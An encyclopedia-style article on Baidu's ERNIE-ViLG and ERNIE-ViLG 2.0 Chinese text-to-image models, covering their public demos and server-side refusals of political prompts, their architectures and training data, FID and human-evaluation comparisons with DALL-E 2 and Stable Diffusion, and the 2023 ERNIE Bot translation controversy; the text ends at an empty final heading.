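# ERNIE-ViLG: Baidu's Chinese text-to-image models and their political content filtering

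## Baidu's image generators and how the public could use them

Baidu, the company behind China's best-known search engine, built ERNIE-ViLG and ERNIE-ViLG 2.0, two AI models that make pictures from written descriptions in Chinese. ERNIE-ViLG dates from December 2021 and has 10 billion parameters, while ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 dates from 2022 and has about 24 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. In August 2022 Baidu let the public try the technology through a demo and an art website called Wenxin Yige (文心一格). Users typed a description of the picture they wanted, called a prompt, and soon noticed that many political prompts brought back a refusal instead of a picture.

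Both models belong to Wenxin (文心), the family of large models that Baidu calls ERNIE in English. The family included more than 20 large models, according to AIwire's *Baidu Debuts Latest AI Tech at Annual Conference* (2022), a reprint of a Baidu press release from 21 July 2022. The art service's name, Wenxin Yige, is easy to confuse with Wenxin Yiyan (文心一言), the Chinese name of ERNIE Bot, the chatbot that Baidu released in March 2023.

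The first paper, *ERNIE-ViLG* (2021), appeared in December 2021 and describes a single network that can draw a picture for a caption or write a caption for a picture. Wenxin Yige followed in August 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022), Baidu put a demo on its own platform late that month and then another on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and host small applications. The Hugging Face demo was under the account of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's machine learning framework, and its change log (PaddlePaddle, *ERNIE-ViLG*, 2022) begins on 29 August. Feng, Zhang and colleagues described the second model in *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (2022) in October, and published the paper in 2023 in the proceedings of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

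### Two ways of making a picture, and a way of scoring it

The 2021 model is autoregressive, meaning it generates one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Chatbots generate text the same way. For pictures, the tokens are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a separate network first learns to represent an image as a grid of these codes. The model predicts codes until the grid is full, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels.

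ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 is a diffusion model. In training, the developers add random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of it from the whole image at each step. Feng and colleagues point out that the early steps mostly settle the layout and the late ones refine the details.

Both methods involve chance, so one prompt can produce many different pictures, some much better than others. With reranking, developers generate several images for a prompt, use another model to score how well each matches the text, and keep the best match. This is legitimate, but it makes results harder to compare. If one company shows the best of ten pictures and its rival shows the first one it generated, part of the difference in quality comes from the selection.

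The score that recurs most often in papers on image generation is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network built to classify photographs, and record a long list of numbers (a feature vector) for each image. They then summarise each set by the mean μ of its vectors and by their covariance Σ, which captures how the numbers spread and vary together. With *r* for real and *g* for generated:

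$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term measures how far apart the two means are, and the second compares the spreads. A lower score is better, and at zero the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Feng and colleagues report 14.70 for the 2021 model and 6.75 for version 2.0. They use the "zero-shot FID-30k" variant, which takes 30,000 generated images and captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs that the model was not specially trained on.

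FID doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so shuffling the pictures among the captions would leave the score unchanged. A model that reproduced real photographs would score very well. FID also describes a whole set of pictures and can't be used to judge a particular one. Because Inception was trained on photographs, its features are of doubtful use for judging ink painting or anime, which is much of what people wanted from Baidu's generators. Scores also vary with the number of images, so a score from 5,000 pictures isn't comparable with one from 30,000.

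### What users could download, and what stayed with Baidu

Developers could install ERNIE-ViLG from PaddleHub, Baidu's library of ready-made models. The module's name and its place in such a library suggest that the model itself came with it. The code that Baidu published there does something much smaller:

1. It sends a pair of access keys to Baidu's Wenxin server and gets a temporary token back.
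2. It sends the prompt to the same server, with the name of a style such as oil painting or cartoon, and receives a task number.
3. It keeps asking whether the task has finished.
4. Once the server reports that the pictures are ready, it downloads them and by default saves up to six.

Baidu's servers generated all the images. The Hugging Face demo was a web page built on this module, so prompts typed there also went to Baidu. Neither the module nor the demo's code contains a list of forbidden words. When Baidu's server returned an error message the module didn't recognise, the module passed it to the demo, which displayed it in a status box. The refusals users saw after entering political prompts therefore almost certainly came from Baidu, and Hugging Face had no word list to inspect or switch off.

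The final code for the Hugging Face demo identifies the language of each prompt and, unless it is Chinese, sends the text through Baidu's translation module. The page had a tip about this, and its sample prompts included some in English, Japanese and Korean. Translation seems to have been added later, since discussion number 8 on the demo's Hugging Face page is a user's proposal for an English–Chinese translator. In old tests that used English prompts, a bad picture could therefore have resulted from the translation, and so could a refusal, if the Chinese version contained a word that Baidu blocked.

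Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in the same month and published the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it at home, alter it and remove the safety filter that came with the software. This kind of release is called open weights. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and checked users' requests, and Baidu's arrangement was similar. A company that hosts its model can refuse a prompt, change the rules overnight or replace the model, and outsiders see only the output.

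Some tutorials nevertheless called ERNIE-ViLG open source, including ByteXD's *How to Run ERNIE-ViLG AI Art Generator in Google Colab Free*, which shows readers how to copy the Hugging Face demo into Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser. Readers copied only the web page and the module, and their prompts still went to Baidu. The mistake is understandable because the copied code was public and did produce pictures. PaddlePaddle was clearer in its instructions for a related toolkit, which tell users to apply for their own keys and warn that the system needs an internet connection.

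The evidence suggests that Baidu never published ERNIE-ViLG's weights. The module doesn't contain them, and later documentation for Baidu's ERNIE Bot developer kit again describes image generation as a hosted service, under the name "ernie-vilg-v2". In July 2026, the company's Hugging Face collections included Baidu's *ERNIE-Image*, ERNIE 4.5 and Qianfan-VL, but not ERNIE-ViLG. Its absence from one page is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the rest. Baidu did release the weights of a later image model, ERNIE-Image, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu open-sources Ernie-Image model, bringing top-tier rendering to consumer GPUs* (April 2026).

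### Which model ran behind the demo

Press reports on the blocked prompts described the demo using figures for the 2021 model. MIT Technology Review and The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* both reported 10 billion parameters and 145 million image-text pairs. They compared these figures with those for DALL-E 2, which has 3.5 billion parameters and 650 million pairs, and Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters and 2.3 billion pairs. Later in the autumn, however, the Hugging Face page listed the model as ERNIE-ViLG 2.0, which has more than twice the reported number of parameters and was trained on 170 million pairs.

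The page's history explains part of the mismatch. An earlier copy of its code, Hugging Face's *ERNIE-ViLG*, gives no version number for the model. PaddlePaddle (2022) logged the change to "2.0" on 29 October, about six weeks after MIT Technology Review ran its tests. A Hugging Face employee had proposed the new wording to tell users about an update. If the employee was right, Baidu had switched to 2.0 by 29 October.

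It is harder to say how much earlier the switch might have happened, because Baidu could replace the model on its server without changing any code that users could see. The older copy of the demo hints at an earlier switch, since it already offered pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same size as Feng and colleagues' published samples from version 2.0. But Baidu could have reached that size by adding an upscaler to the older model. The size option itself may also have arrived only in October, since the proposal to add it comes directly before the proposal to change the version number in the list of discussions.

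Users also did not know whether the demo ran a full-size model. They asked about this in three threads on its forum, including BladedSupernova's *Does the DEMO page use the largest ERNIE model?*, and the forum's index shows no reply to two of them. Baidu declined to comment to MIT Technology Review. The figure of 10 billion parameters reported in the press matches the 2021 paper, which was the only paper on ERNIE-ViLG at the time. No public information links that figure to the model that generated the demo's images.

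People who used the demo after October 2022 were probably using some form of version 2.0, but it is unclear which version ran in August and September. This uncertainty has little effect on the findings about blocked prompts, because a user whose prompt was refused saw no picture from either model. Judgements of picture quality from those first weeks, however, apply to whatever Baidu was serving at the time, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the model in either paper.

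### Wenxin Yige and the later services

Wenxin Yige was the version for ordinary consumers. Users typed a description and chose a style and the picture's dimensions, according to the software directory entry *文心一格*. The entry lists traditional Chinese art, oil painting, watercolour, anime and realistic rendering among the styles, and names ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 as the underlying model. Another directory, Toolmage, classes the service as "freemium", meaning that basic use was free and Baidu charged for more. Neither directory gives prices. Directories like these tend to repeat marketing copy, but they are good enough for a general description of the service.

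The public could also use the models through ERNIE Bot. In March 2023 Chinese users began to suspect that the chatbot was translating their requests into English and passing them to a foreign image generator. They posted examples such as a picture of a turkey, the bird, in response to a request for Turkey, the country. TechNode's *Baidu denies claims its ERNIE Bot tool is piggybacking on other ChatGPT* (2023) reports Baidu's reply that its own ERNIE-ViLG made the pictures. The turkey picture doesn't disprove this, because part of the training data for version 2.0 consisted of images with English captions that Baidu had machine-translated into Chinese. One possible cause is that the caption on a photograph of the bird was mistranslated as the country's name, which would teach a model this error without any foreign generator being involved.

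The Hugging Face demo later stopped working. In July 2023, a user asked in *Hello ????* for someone to repair it (hullajump, 2023), and another user answered "nope". In November 2025, the page showed only a runtime error.

It is uncertain whether Wenxin Yige still runs in December 2026. The latest dated mentions are from August 2025, when Toolmage added its entry and Tsinghua University Press published *AI 绘画与 AI 短视频 6 项全能应用* (尹 [Yin], 2025), a manual on AI art and video that covers Wenxin Yige among 13 mainstream tools. Neither mention proves that the service was open even then, because an author finishes such a book months before publication and directories often keep listing products after they close.

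## How the two models turn Chinese text into a picture

Baidu seems never to have released either model's weights, so its two papers are the main source on how the models work. The methods they describe have little in common.

### The 2021 model: a picture as 1,024 tokens

The 2021 model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. Transformers work on sequences of tokens, so Baidu's researchers first needed a way to write a picture as a sequence. *ERNIE-ViLG* uses an existing network called VQGAN for this. VQGAN's encoder reduces an image of 256 × 256 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 cells, each holding a list of numbers. VQGAN then compares each list with the 8,192 entries of a codebook it learned in training, and keeps only the index of the closest entry. The picture is now a sequence of 1,024 whole numbers, which VQGAN's decoder can turn back into pixels.

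An index into 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the whole picture compresses from 197 kilobytes of raw pixels to about 1.7 kilobytes. VQGAN partly makes up for the lost detail with adversarial training. A second network is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images, which pushes the decoder towards sharper output.

The transformer itself has 48 layers and learns drawing and captioning together. Call the text tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ and the image tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$, with *n* = 1,024. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, has one part for each task:

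$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log P(z_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_m,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1})}_{\text{text to image}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{m} -\log P(t_k \mid z_1,\dots,z_n,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})}_{\text{image to text}}$$

Each token adds a penalty that is larger when the model gave the correct answer less probability, rising from 0.69 at one half to 4.6 at one in a hundred. Baidu's researchers expected that sharing one set of parameters between both tasks would help the model connect words with what they look like. That's plausible, but they didn't train a version on only one of the tasks, so it is unclear whether learning to write captions improved the pictures.

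In each layer of a transformer, tokens receive information from other tokens through a process called attention. A mask blocks some of these connections. During training the input includes the complete picture, so without a mask the model could copy the token it has to predict. For drawing, each image token has access to the whole text but only to the image tokens before it. For captioning, the picture comes first and its tokens all have access to each other, while each word has access to the picture and the words before it. The model uses the same parameters for both tasks.

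Full attention among 1,024 image tokens takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used a sparse attention scheme from OpenAI's first DALL-E. Some layers connect an image token only with others in its row, some only with those in its column, and the last layer only with those in the surrounding 11 × 11 neighbourhood. (The paper gives the same layer numbers for rows and columns, evidently a misprint, so it is unclear which layers handle which.) In early tests, this sped up training by about 25% and halved GPU memory use, and the loss fell just as well as with full attention.

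The model draws a picture one cell at a time. For each of the 1,024 cells, it computes a probability for each of the 8,192 codes and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It can't go back and change an early code that turns out badly.

One weakness of this design is that the transformer and the decoder train separately, so neither can adapt to the other. Training them together is difficult because a codebook lookup has no gradient, the signal used to adjust a network's parameters. *ERNIE-ViLG* proposes skipping the lookup and feeding the transformer's last layer into the decoder through a small learned mapping. The researchers tested this on a transformer of about 300 million parameters, with a simpler image tokeniser than VQGAN. Joint training lowered FID from 41.4 to 39.9. The separately trained decoder scored 21.7 when given the correct tokens of real images, which suggests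 that the small transformer's poor choice of tokens harmed image quality far more than the decoder did.

The 10-billion-parameter model did not use this joint training. Adversarial training and very large models are both prone to instability, so the researchers left combining them for later. Joint training therefore had no effect on the full-size model's pictures, although it is prominent in the paper's abstract.

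### Version 2.0: removing noise from a compressed image

ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 uses latent diffusion, as Stable Diffusion does, and has no codebook. An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid with four ordinary numbers per cell, and the diffusion process runs on that grid, which takes much less computation than running it on pixels.

In training, the researchers take a compressed image $x_0$, choose one of 1,000 timesteps at random and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

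$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule. It is close to 1 at the low timesteps, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 near timestep 1,000, where hardly anything but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the timestep and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

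$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \rVert^2\right]$$

The denoising network also receives the text, which the formula omits. A text encoder turns the prompt, up to 77 tokens, into lists of numbers that the network uses through attention. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input to capture the overall layout and then enlarges it to restore the detail.

The model uses only 50 of the 1,000 timesteps to make a picture. It also uses classifier-free guidance, in which it predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference so that the picture matches the text more closely. Each of the 50 steps changes the whole image, so a mistake in an early step is easier to correct than a bad token in the 2021 model.

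### Extra hints during training

Image generators in 2022 often mixed up attributes. Given "a green cup and a blue cell phone", one of Baidu's test prompts, a model might colour both objects blue or leave one out. Feng and colleagues blamed this partly on ordinary training, which gives equal weight to every word of a caption and every patch of an image, so they added several hints about what matters.

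For half of the training samples, a language tool called jieba labels each word's part of speech, and a marker for that label goes in front of the word. To increase the attention that image tokens give to keywords (nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, quantifiers and pronouns), the researchers also multiply the raw attention scores by 1.01. A score of 5 becomes 5.05, which increases the keyword's share by about 5% before the shares are rescaled to add up to one. A negative score becomes more negative, so the change slightly amplifies existing differences and doesn't always favour keywords. Scores between image tokens are multiplied by the same factor, so words like "of" and "the" receive relatively less attention.

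The hints for pictures come from an object detector, again on half of the samples. Errors inside the regions of prominent objects count 10% more than errors elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathbb{E}\left[W \cdot \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \rVert^2\right], \qquad W = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{inside a detected object} \\ 1 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

A caption may not mention an object that the detector finds, which leaves the model with no word to connect with that region. In the paper's example, the detector finds a bowl next to a dog and a cat, so the researchers add "bowl" to the caption. They also replace some captions at random with ones from a captioning model, because text from the web is often vague or long-winded.

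All of this happens only in training. A user's prompt goes into the finished model without markers, extra weights or added words.

Feng and colleagues tested the hints by training smaller models with and without them. Early in training, the model with hints did as well after 100 million samples as the plain one did after 200 million. Extra weight on objects didn't help reliably until the researchers also added the labels and generated captions. The evidence that the hints improved colours and other details is weaker than the evidence that they sped up learning. The researchers scored the pictures with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text, and the largest gain in any category of prompts was 0.008. The paper gives no margin of error for these gains, and the researchers concede that CLIP is poor at judging relations between several objects.

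### Ten networks for 1,000 timesteps

Most diffusion models of the time used one network at every noise level. Feng and colleagues suspected that one set of parameters was not enough to do this well, because forming a layout from noise differs from sharpening details such as fur. They divided the 1,000 timesteps into ten equal blocks and gave each block its own U-Net, which they call a denoising expert.

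Each timestep's expert number is the timestep divided by 100, rounded down. Timestep 730, for example, goes to expert 7, which handles timesteps 700 to 799. Generating a picture starts with expert 9 and ends with expert 0. If the 50 steps are evenly spaced, each expert runs for five of them.

Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) described a similar model from NVIDIA a few days later in *eDiff-I*, with direct evidence that the stages differ. When they switched to a different prompt for the last 7% of the steps, the picture did not visibly change, so the network was no longer using the text by then. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Architecture Multi-Expert Diffusion Models*, explain the difference in terms of spatial frequency: the early steps restore broad shapes, and fine structure such as hair and wrinkles appears only as the noise recedes.

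Each U-Net has 2.2 billion parameters and the shared text encoder has 1.3 billion. Ten U-Nets and one encoder come to 23.3 billion, and rounding probably explains why Baidu gives the total as about 24 billion. Only one U-Net runs at each step, so a step takes no more computation than it would with a single U-Net, but all ten have to be stored.

| | One expert | Ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3.5 billion | about 24 billion |
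| U-Net parameters active in a step | 2.2 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Storage at two bytes per parameter | about 7 GB | about 48 GB |
| Training steps in the paper's schedule | 350,000 | 440,000 |
| FID without reranking | 8.07 | 7.23 |
| FID with the best of four images | 7.62 | 6.75 |

The fall in FID from 8.07 to 7.23 may be partly due to extra training rather than the experts. Feng and colleagues trained one U-Net for 350,000 steps and measured 8.07, then made ten copies and trained those for another 90,000 steps, each on its own block. The amount of extra training is unclear. Their pseudocode updates one expert per step, which would give each expert about 9,000 steps, but their description could also mean 90,000 steps for every expert. The extra training was therefore between about a quarter of the original amount and about two and a half times as much. The whole run took 18 days on 320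 A100 GPUs.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix is fairer because it gave one network and a pair of experts the same total number of training samples. They performed about equally at 400 million samples, and the pair did better with more training. In a similar comparison, Balaji and colleagues trained one model for 800,000 iterations and used the same total number of iterations for a shared model that they later split into four experts. The experts had better FID scores and matched the prompt more closely at every setting they tried. Neither test shows whether the improvement came from specialisation or just from having more parameters. This hardly matters to a developer, because the additional parameters don't slow down generation.

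Ten equal blocks may not be the best division. Balaji and colleagues found that experts for the middle of the process added little, and settled on three: one for the noisiest steps, one for the cleanest and one for everything in between. Feng and colleagues saw steady gains up to ten experts and stopped there for lack of computing power. Two years later, *Remix-DiT* (2024), which builds its experts by mixing a smaller set of shared layers, still listed the number of experts, the boundaries between them and the resources needed to train each one separately as unsolved problems.

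### Later models that split the work by noise level

The best-known successor to this idea is Alibaba's video model Wan2.2, released in July 2025. It has one expert for the noisy early steps and another for the later ones, according to the model card, Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B*. Each has about 14 billion parameters, for a total of 27 billion. The card reports a lower validation loss than for Wan2.1, which used a single network, but Alibaba also trained the new version on 83% more videos, so the experts may not account for all of the improvement. *Phased DMD* (2025) shows more directly how the experts divide the work. When a faster version of Wan2.2 was stopped after the high-noise expert had finished, the videos already had their layout and movement but lacked fine detail.

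Storage is still the main drawback. According to Wan-AI's model card, GPU memory use is nearly unchanged. That can only be true if the idle expert is stored elsewhere, and the software has an option to move it off the GPU. In *HeteroVDiff*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to run a model of this type on a phone with about 11 GB of available memory. Wan2.2's two experts would have needed 28 GB even at one byte per parameter, so they chose a model whose second expert is a small add-on to the first, adding 120 million parameters to a base of 1.4 billion.

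Many recent image models have replaced the fixed timetable with small experts inside the layers of one network. A learned component called a router decides which experts process each part of the image. *Expert Race* (2025) contrasts this approach with the manual split in Baidu's and NVIDIA's models. The router in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) receives the timestep as an input. The router in *DyLoMo-DiT* (November 2026) doesn't receive it directly, yet 47% of the model's experts did more than 80% of their work in either the noisier or the cleaner half of the process. This is good evidence for Feng and colleagues' hunch that different noise levels need different parameters, but not for their choice of ten equal blocks.

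Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer diffusion model with a single network of 8 billion parameters, a third the size of ERNIE-ViLG 2.0. Baidu has also returned to the autoregressive approach of its 2021 model. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one very large autoregressive model for text, images, video and audio. It predicts image tokens from coarse to fine, with all the tokens of one resolution predicted at the same time, and a separate diffusion model then adds detail.

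### What the models learned from

Baidu trained the 2021 model on 145 million pairs of images and Chinese texts. About 70 million came from Chinese web pages, with each image paired with its alt-text, the short description that a page's author can attach to an image. Another 60 million were queries from Baidu's image search, each paired with a picture that users clicked on. The remaining 15 million came from Conceptual Captions and CC12M, two public English collections whose captions Baidu translated by machine.

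Baidu trained version 2.0 on 170 million image-text pairs. Feng and colleagues name LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as one of the English sources, again with machine-translated captions. They describe the rest only as a series of internal Chinese datasets.

Translating captions gave Baidu many more training images, but made it harder for the model to learn to draw text. If a photograph shows an English shop sign and the caption quotes it in Chinese, the model learns to connect Chinese words with English letters. Feng and colleagues report that version 2.0 could draw the character 福 ("good fortune") on an ornament and the number 20 on a cake, but put meaningless strokes in place of calligraphy in a Chinese-style painting of grapes. They also blame the complexity of Chinese characters, which are not built from a small alphabet. By 2026 Baidu had largely overcome the problem.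 For ERNIE-Image, it used a vision-language model to write new captions for all the training images, with an emphasis on transcribing any visible text. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* gives a score of 0.966 out of 1 on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, which tests long passages of text in pictures.

Baidu's filtering of the web pages was strict. The researchers collected 800 million alt-texts and kept fewer than one in eleven. *ERNIE-ViLG* lists the rules they applied:

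- The text had to be shorter than 15 words.
- It had to contain at least one noun and no special characters.
- An in-house model had to score its match with the image above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of these rules concerns politics. But Chinese censorship already applied to the web pages and Baidu's search engine when the researchers collected the data, so political images could be scarce even if Baidu removed none for this project. The English collections came from outside that system, so the models may well have learned from some pictures that a Chinese search engine would not return.

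## Tests against DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Most of the measured comparisons between Baidu's models and their rivals come from Baidu's own papers. Baidu's researchers computed FID scores, where lower is better, and asked people to compare pictures side by side. Users of the public services also made informal comparisons, and in March 2023 some suspected that Baidu was passing off a foreign model's pictures as its own.

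### FID scores on MS-COCO

The 2021 model had a zero-shot FID of 14.7, against 27.5 for OpenAI's first DALL-E. Ten months later, Feng and colleagues reported 6.75 for version 2.0, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2. They gave no score for Stable Diffusion, but listed latent diffusion, the research model it was based on, at 12.61.

Some of these scores come from one picture per caption and others from the best of several:

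| Model | FID, one picture per caption | FID, best of several | Pictures to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 34.6 | 27.5 | 512 |
| ERNIE-ViLG | – | 14.7 | 60 |
| Latent diffusion | 12.61 | – | – |
| DALL-E 2 | 10.39 | – | – |
| Imagen (Google) | 7.27 | – | – |
| Parti (Google) | – | 7.23 | 16 |
| ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 | 7.23 | 6.75 | 4 |

Reranking can't explain the 2021 model's lead over the first DALL-E, because OpenAI had far more pictures to choose from. It does explain most of version 2.0's apparent lead over Imagen. With one picture per caption, the gap in FID scores shrinks from 0.52 to 0.04. Feng and colleagues give no margin of error for their scores, and they used the guidance strength that gave their model its best score, so it is safest to call the result a tie.

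The lead over DALL-E 2 is more solid. It is over three points without reranking, and even the version with a single denoising expert beat DALL-E 2.

MS-COCO's captions are in English, so Baidu machine-translated them for both models. Translation errors probably didn't hurt the scores much, since FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its caption. When reranking version 2.0's pictures, Feng and colleagues also compared them with the original English captions, which would tend to remove pictures spoiled by a bad translation.

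The abstract of *ERNIE-ViLG* reports a better FID of 7.9. Baidu's researchers got that score after further training the model on MS-COCO and choosing the best of ten pictures, so it isn't comparable with the zero-shot scores above.

### The human test on ViLG-300

Baidu's first human test compared ERNIE-ViLG only with CogView, another Chinese model, and left out DALL-E. Three evaluators rated pictures for 500 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. ERNIE-ViLG scored 2.64 to CogView's 2.20 for relevance to the text, and 2.72 to 2.62 for texture. For each text, the researchers used the best of 60 pictures from ERNIE-ViLG, while they collected CogView's pictures from its public website.

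To test version 2.0, Feng and colleagues built ViLG-300, a set of 300 prompts in parallel Chinese and English. They generated the DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion pictures through the models' public interfaces on 25 October 2022. Five raters compared a set of pictures from version 2.0 with a set from one of the other two models, without knowing which model had made which set. They chose the better set for text match and for image quality (fidelity), or answered that they saw no difference.

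| Raters preferred version 2.0 over | For match to the text | For fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 56.5% ± 3.8 | 58.8% ± 3.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | 68.2% ± 3.8 | 66.5% ± 3.5 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, so version 2.0's lead over DALL-E 2 is modest but unlikely to be chance. Its lead over Stable Diffusion is large. In an outside test from the following month, *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022), twenty students also rated DALL-E 2 above Stable Diffusion for counting (65.7% against 54.4%) and faces (81.7% against 70.2%), with almost no difference for shapes.

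The main weakness of Baidu's test is its choice of prompts, which the confidence intervals don't cover. Feng and colleagues randomly drew 150 prompts each from DrawBench, which Google made for Imagen, and the set Baidu had written for its 2021 model. They single out colours, complex scenes, geography, scenes and cartoons as strengths of version 2.0, and all of these categories except colours come from Baidu's set. Of the 24 geography prompts, 12 name places in China, including the Forbidden City and Hangzhou's West Lake. DrawBench is biased too, with American prompts such as one about Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI.

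Some prompts were mistranslated in each direction. In a copy of the prompts on Hugging Face, *ViLG-300.csv*, the Chinese name for a Ragdoll, a breed of cat, becomes "puppet cat" in three English prompts, and a lit stove becomes "an ignited kitchen sink". DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had little chance of doing well on those. The Chinese version of "a cat on the left of a dog" puts the cat on the right, and in another Chinese prompt a baby fennec fox sneezing onto a strawberry becomes a human baby. These mistakes tend to hurt whichever model uses the translation, so their effects may partly cancel out.

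Feng and colleagues removed DrawBench's prompts about drawing text, along with those containing rare or misspelled words, because they aren't comparable across languages. That is a fair reason, but the removal also excluded a task that Baidu admits version 2.0 often failed. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also spelled poorly in 2022, so it is unclear which model benefited. Feng and colleagues also concede that version 2.0 needed to improve at handling the number of objects and the relations between them. ViLG-300 has 18 counting prompts, such as "three cats and two dogs sitting on the grass".

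The raters didn't know which model made each picture, but sharpness could have influenced them. Version 2.0 produced pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while Stable Diffusion's were 512 by 512. Sharper pictures are an advantage for users, but some of the lead in fidelity may come from resolution alone. This matters less in the comparison with DALL-E 2, whose pictures were as large as Baidu's.

Other researchers later used ViLG-300 to compare four newer models in *Paragraph-to-Image Generation with Information-Enriched Diffusion Model* (2023). Two expert evaluators very often called a tie on faithfulness to the text. The paper attributes the ties to the many simple prompts, which all four models handled well. ViLG-300 includes "a kitten" and "a full moon", for example. The comparison did not include version 2.0, so it does not test Baidu's result. Outsiders could hardly re-test that model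 because it ran only on Baidu's servers.

### What users found

Baidu's models had their strongest advantage, if any, in their knowledge of Chinese subjects, which ViLG-300 only partly covers. According to MIT Technology Review's *There’s no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI*, a Chinese video creator tried prompts about historical figures, celebrities and food, and found ERNIE-ViLG more accurate than DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Japanese anime fans also preferred its pictures. The magazine thought this was probably because the model's training data included more anime.

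There is good reason to expect such an advantage, because translating a Chinese prompt for an English-language model can lose its meaning. *AltDiffusion*, a paper on a multilingual image generator, gives the example of the painter Qi Baishi, whose name may become "white stone" in English.

The article doesn't report how many prompts the video creator tried or how he chose among the pictures, and a few lucky results can decide a small comparison. He presumably knew which model had made each picture. OpenAI restricted pictures of public figures' faces, so a poor result from DALL-E 2 on a celebrity prompt may reflect those rules rather than the model's ability. Fans who share their favourite anime pictures online also leave out the failures.

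On the Hugging Face demo's forum, hullajump wrote in *ERNIE-VILG API is a strange experience* that the model was good at faces but didn't know old Chinese subjects such as the forms of the ancient dragons. This complaint is no better as evidence than the praise, because the only prompt in the post is about a family of beavers in a rap artist's studio, which hullajump had translated into Chinese with Google Translate.

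### The turkey and the crane

In the week after its launch on 16 March 2023, ERNIE Bot drew a turkey for the country Turkey and, when asked in Chinese for a construction crane, drew the bird. Chinese uses different words for the two meanings in each case, so the confusion seemed to come from English. The journalist Coco Feng (2023) reports in *Chinese search giant Baidu defends AI research capabilities* that the art influencer Liu Dake asked whether Baidu was just translating prompts and giving them to a foreign generator such as Stable Diffusion. Liu also noticed that ERNIE Bot drew white people unless the prompt gave a nationality.

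On 23 March, Baidu replied that ERNIE-ViLG had made the pictures. By noon that day, ERNIE Bot could distinguish the two kinds of crane. A prompt for Turkey now produced a hot-air balloon and a young Turkish girl, according to TechNode.

Baidu's reply, as reported in the press, did not explain the errors, so any account of their cause is inference. Mistranslated training captions may have caused the turkey error, and could also explain the crane and two other errors. *Baidu’s AI Image Generation Is a Literal Meme Machine* (Li, 2023) reports that ERNIE Bot drew an animal for a computer mouse, and a vehicle for a bus, the part of a computer that carries data.

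Baidu also had many pictures with original Chinese captions, which weakens this explanation. Photographs of computer mice with the right Chinese name should easily outnumber those with a mistranslated one. Only about a tenth of the 2021 model's training pairs had translated captions. The share for version 2.0 is unknown, but it could have been much larger because Baidu also trained that model on LAION.

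TechNode describes another test, in which an influencer asked ERNIE Bot for "yikeyidouzi", which makes no sense in Chinese but translates word for word as "one can bean". ERNIE Bot drew a can of beans. The Chinese word for "can" here presumably means only "be able to", so the link to a tin can depends on the English word's two meanings. A model might conceivably learn this link from bad captions, but a simpler explanation is that the system translated the prompt into English.

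Li's other examples are less clear. ERNIE Bot drew a flaming lion's head for the braised pork meatballs called "lion's head", and chickens merged with cups for "three-cup chicken". A literal translation would cause such errors, but so would a Chinese model that didn't know the dishes. For an iPhone, it drew a smartphone and an apple. This counts somewhat against the theory that prompts were translated for a foreign model, because a competent translator would probably have kept the product's name.

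The food errors are also surprising because the video creator had praised ERNIE-ViLG's pictures of food six months earlier. ERNIE Bot may have rewritten or translated prompts before passing them to the image model. The quick repair is consistent with this, since Baidu could correct a prompt-processing step within hours, whereas the full training of version 2.0 took 18 days.

Translated prompts wouldn't show that a foreign model made the pictures, because Baidu could have sent the English text, or a poor translation back into Chinese, to a model of its own. The white faces don't show it either, because Stable Diffusion and ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 both learned from LAION's captioned web images and could share that dataset's biases. The examples are fairly good evidence of translation somewhere in the system, but weak evidence against Baidu's statement that ERNIE-ViLG made the pictures.

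### ERNIE-Image and its rivals in 2026

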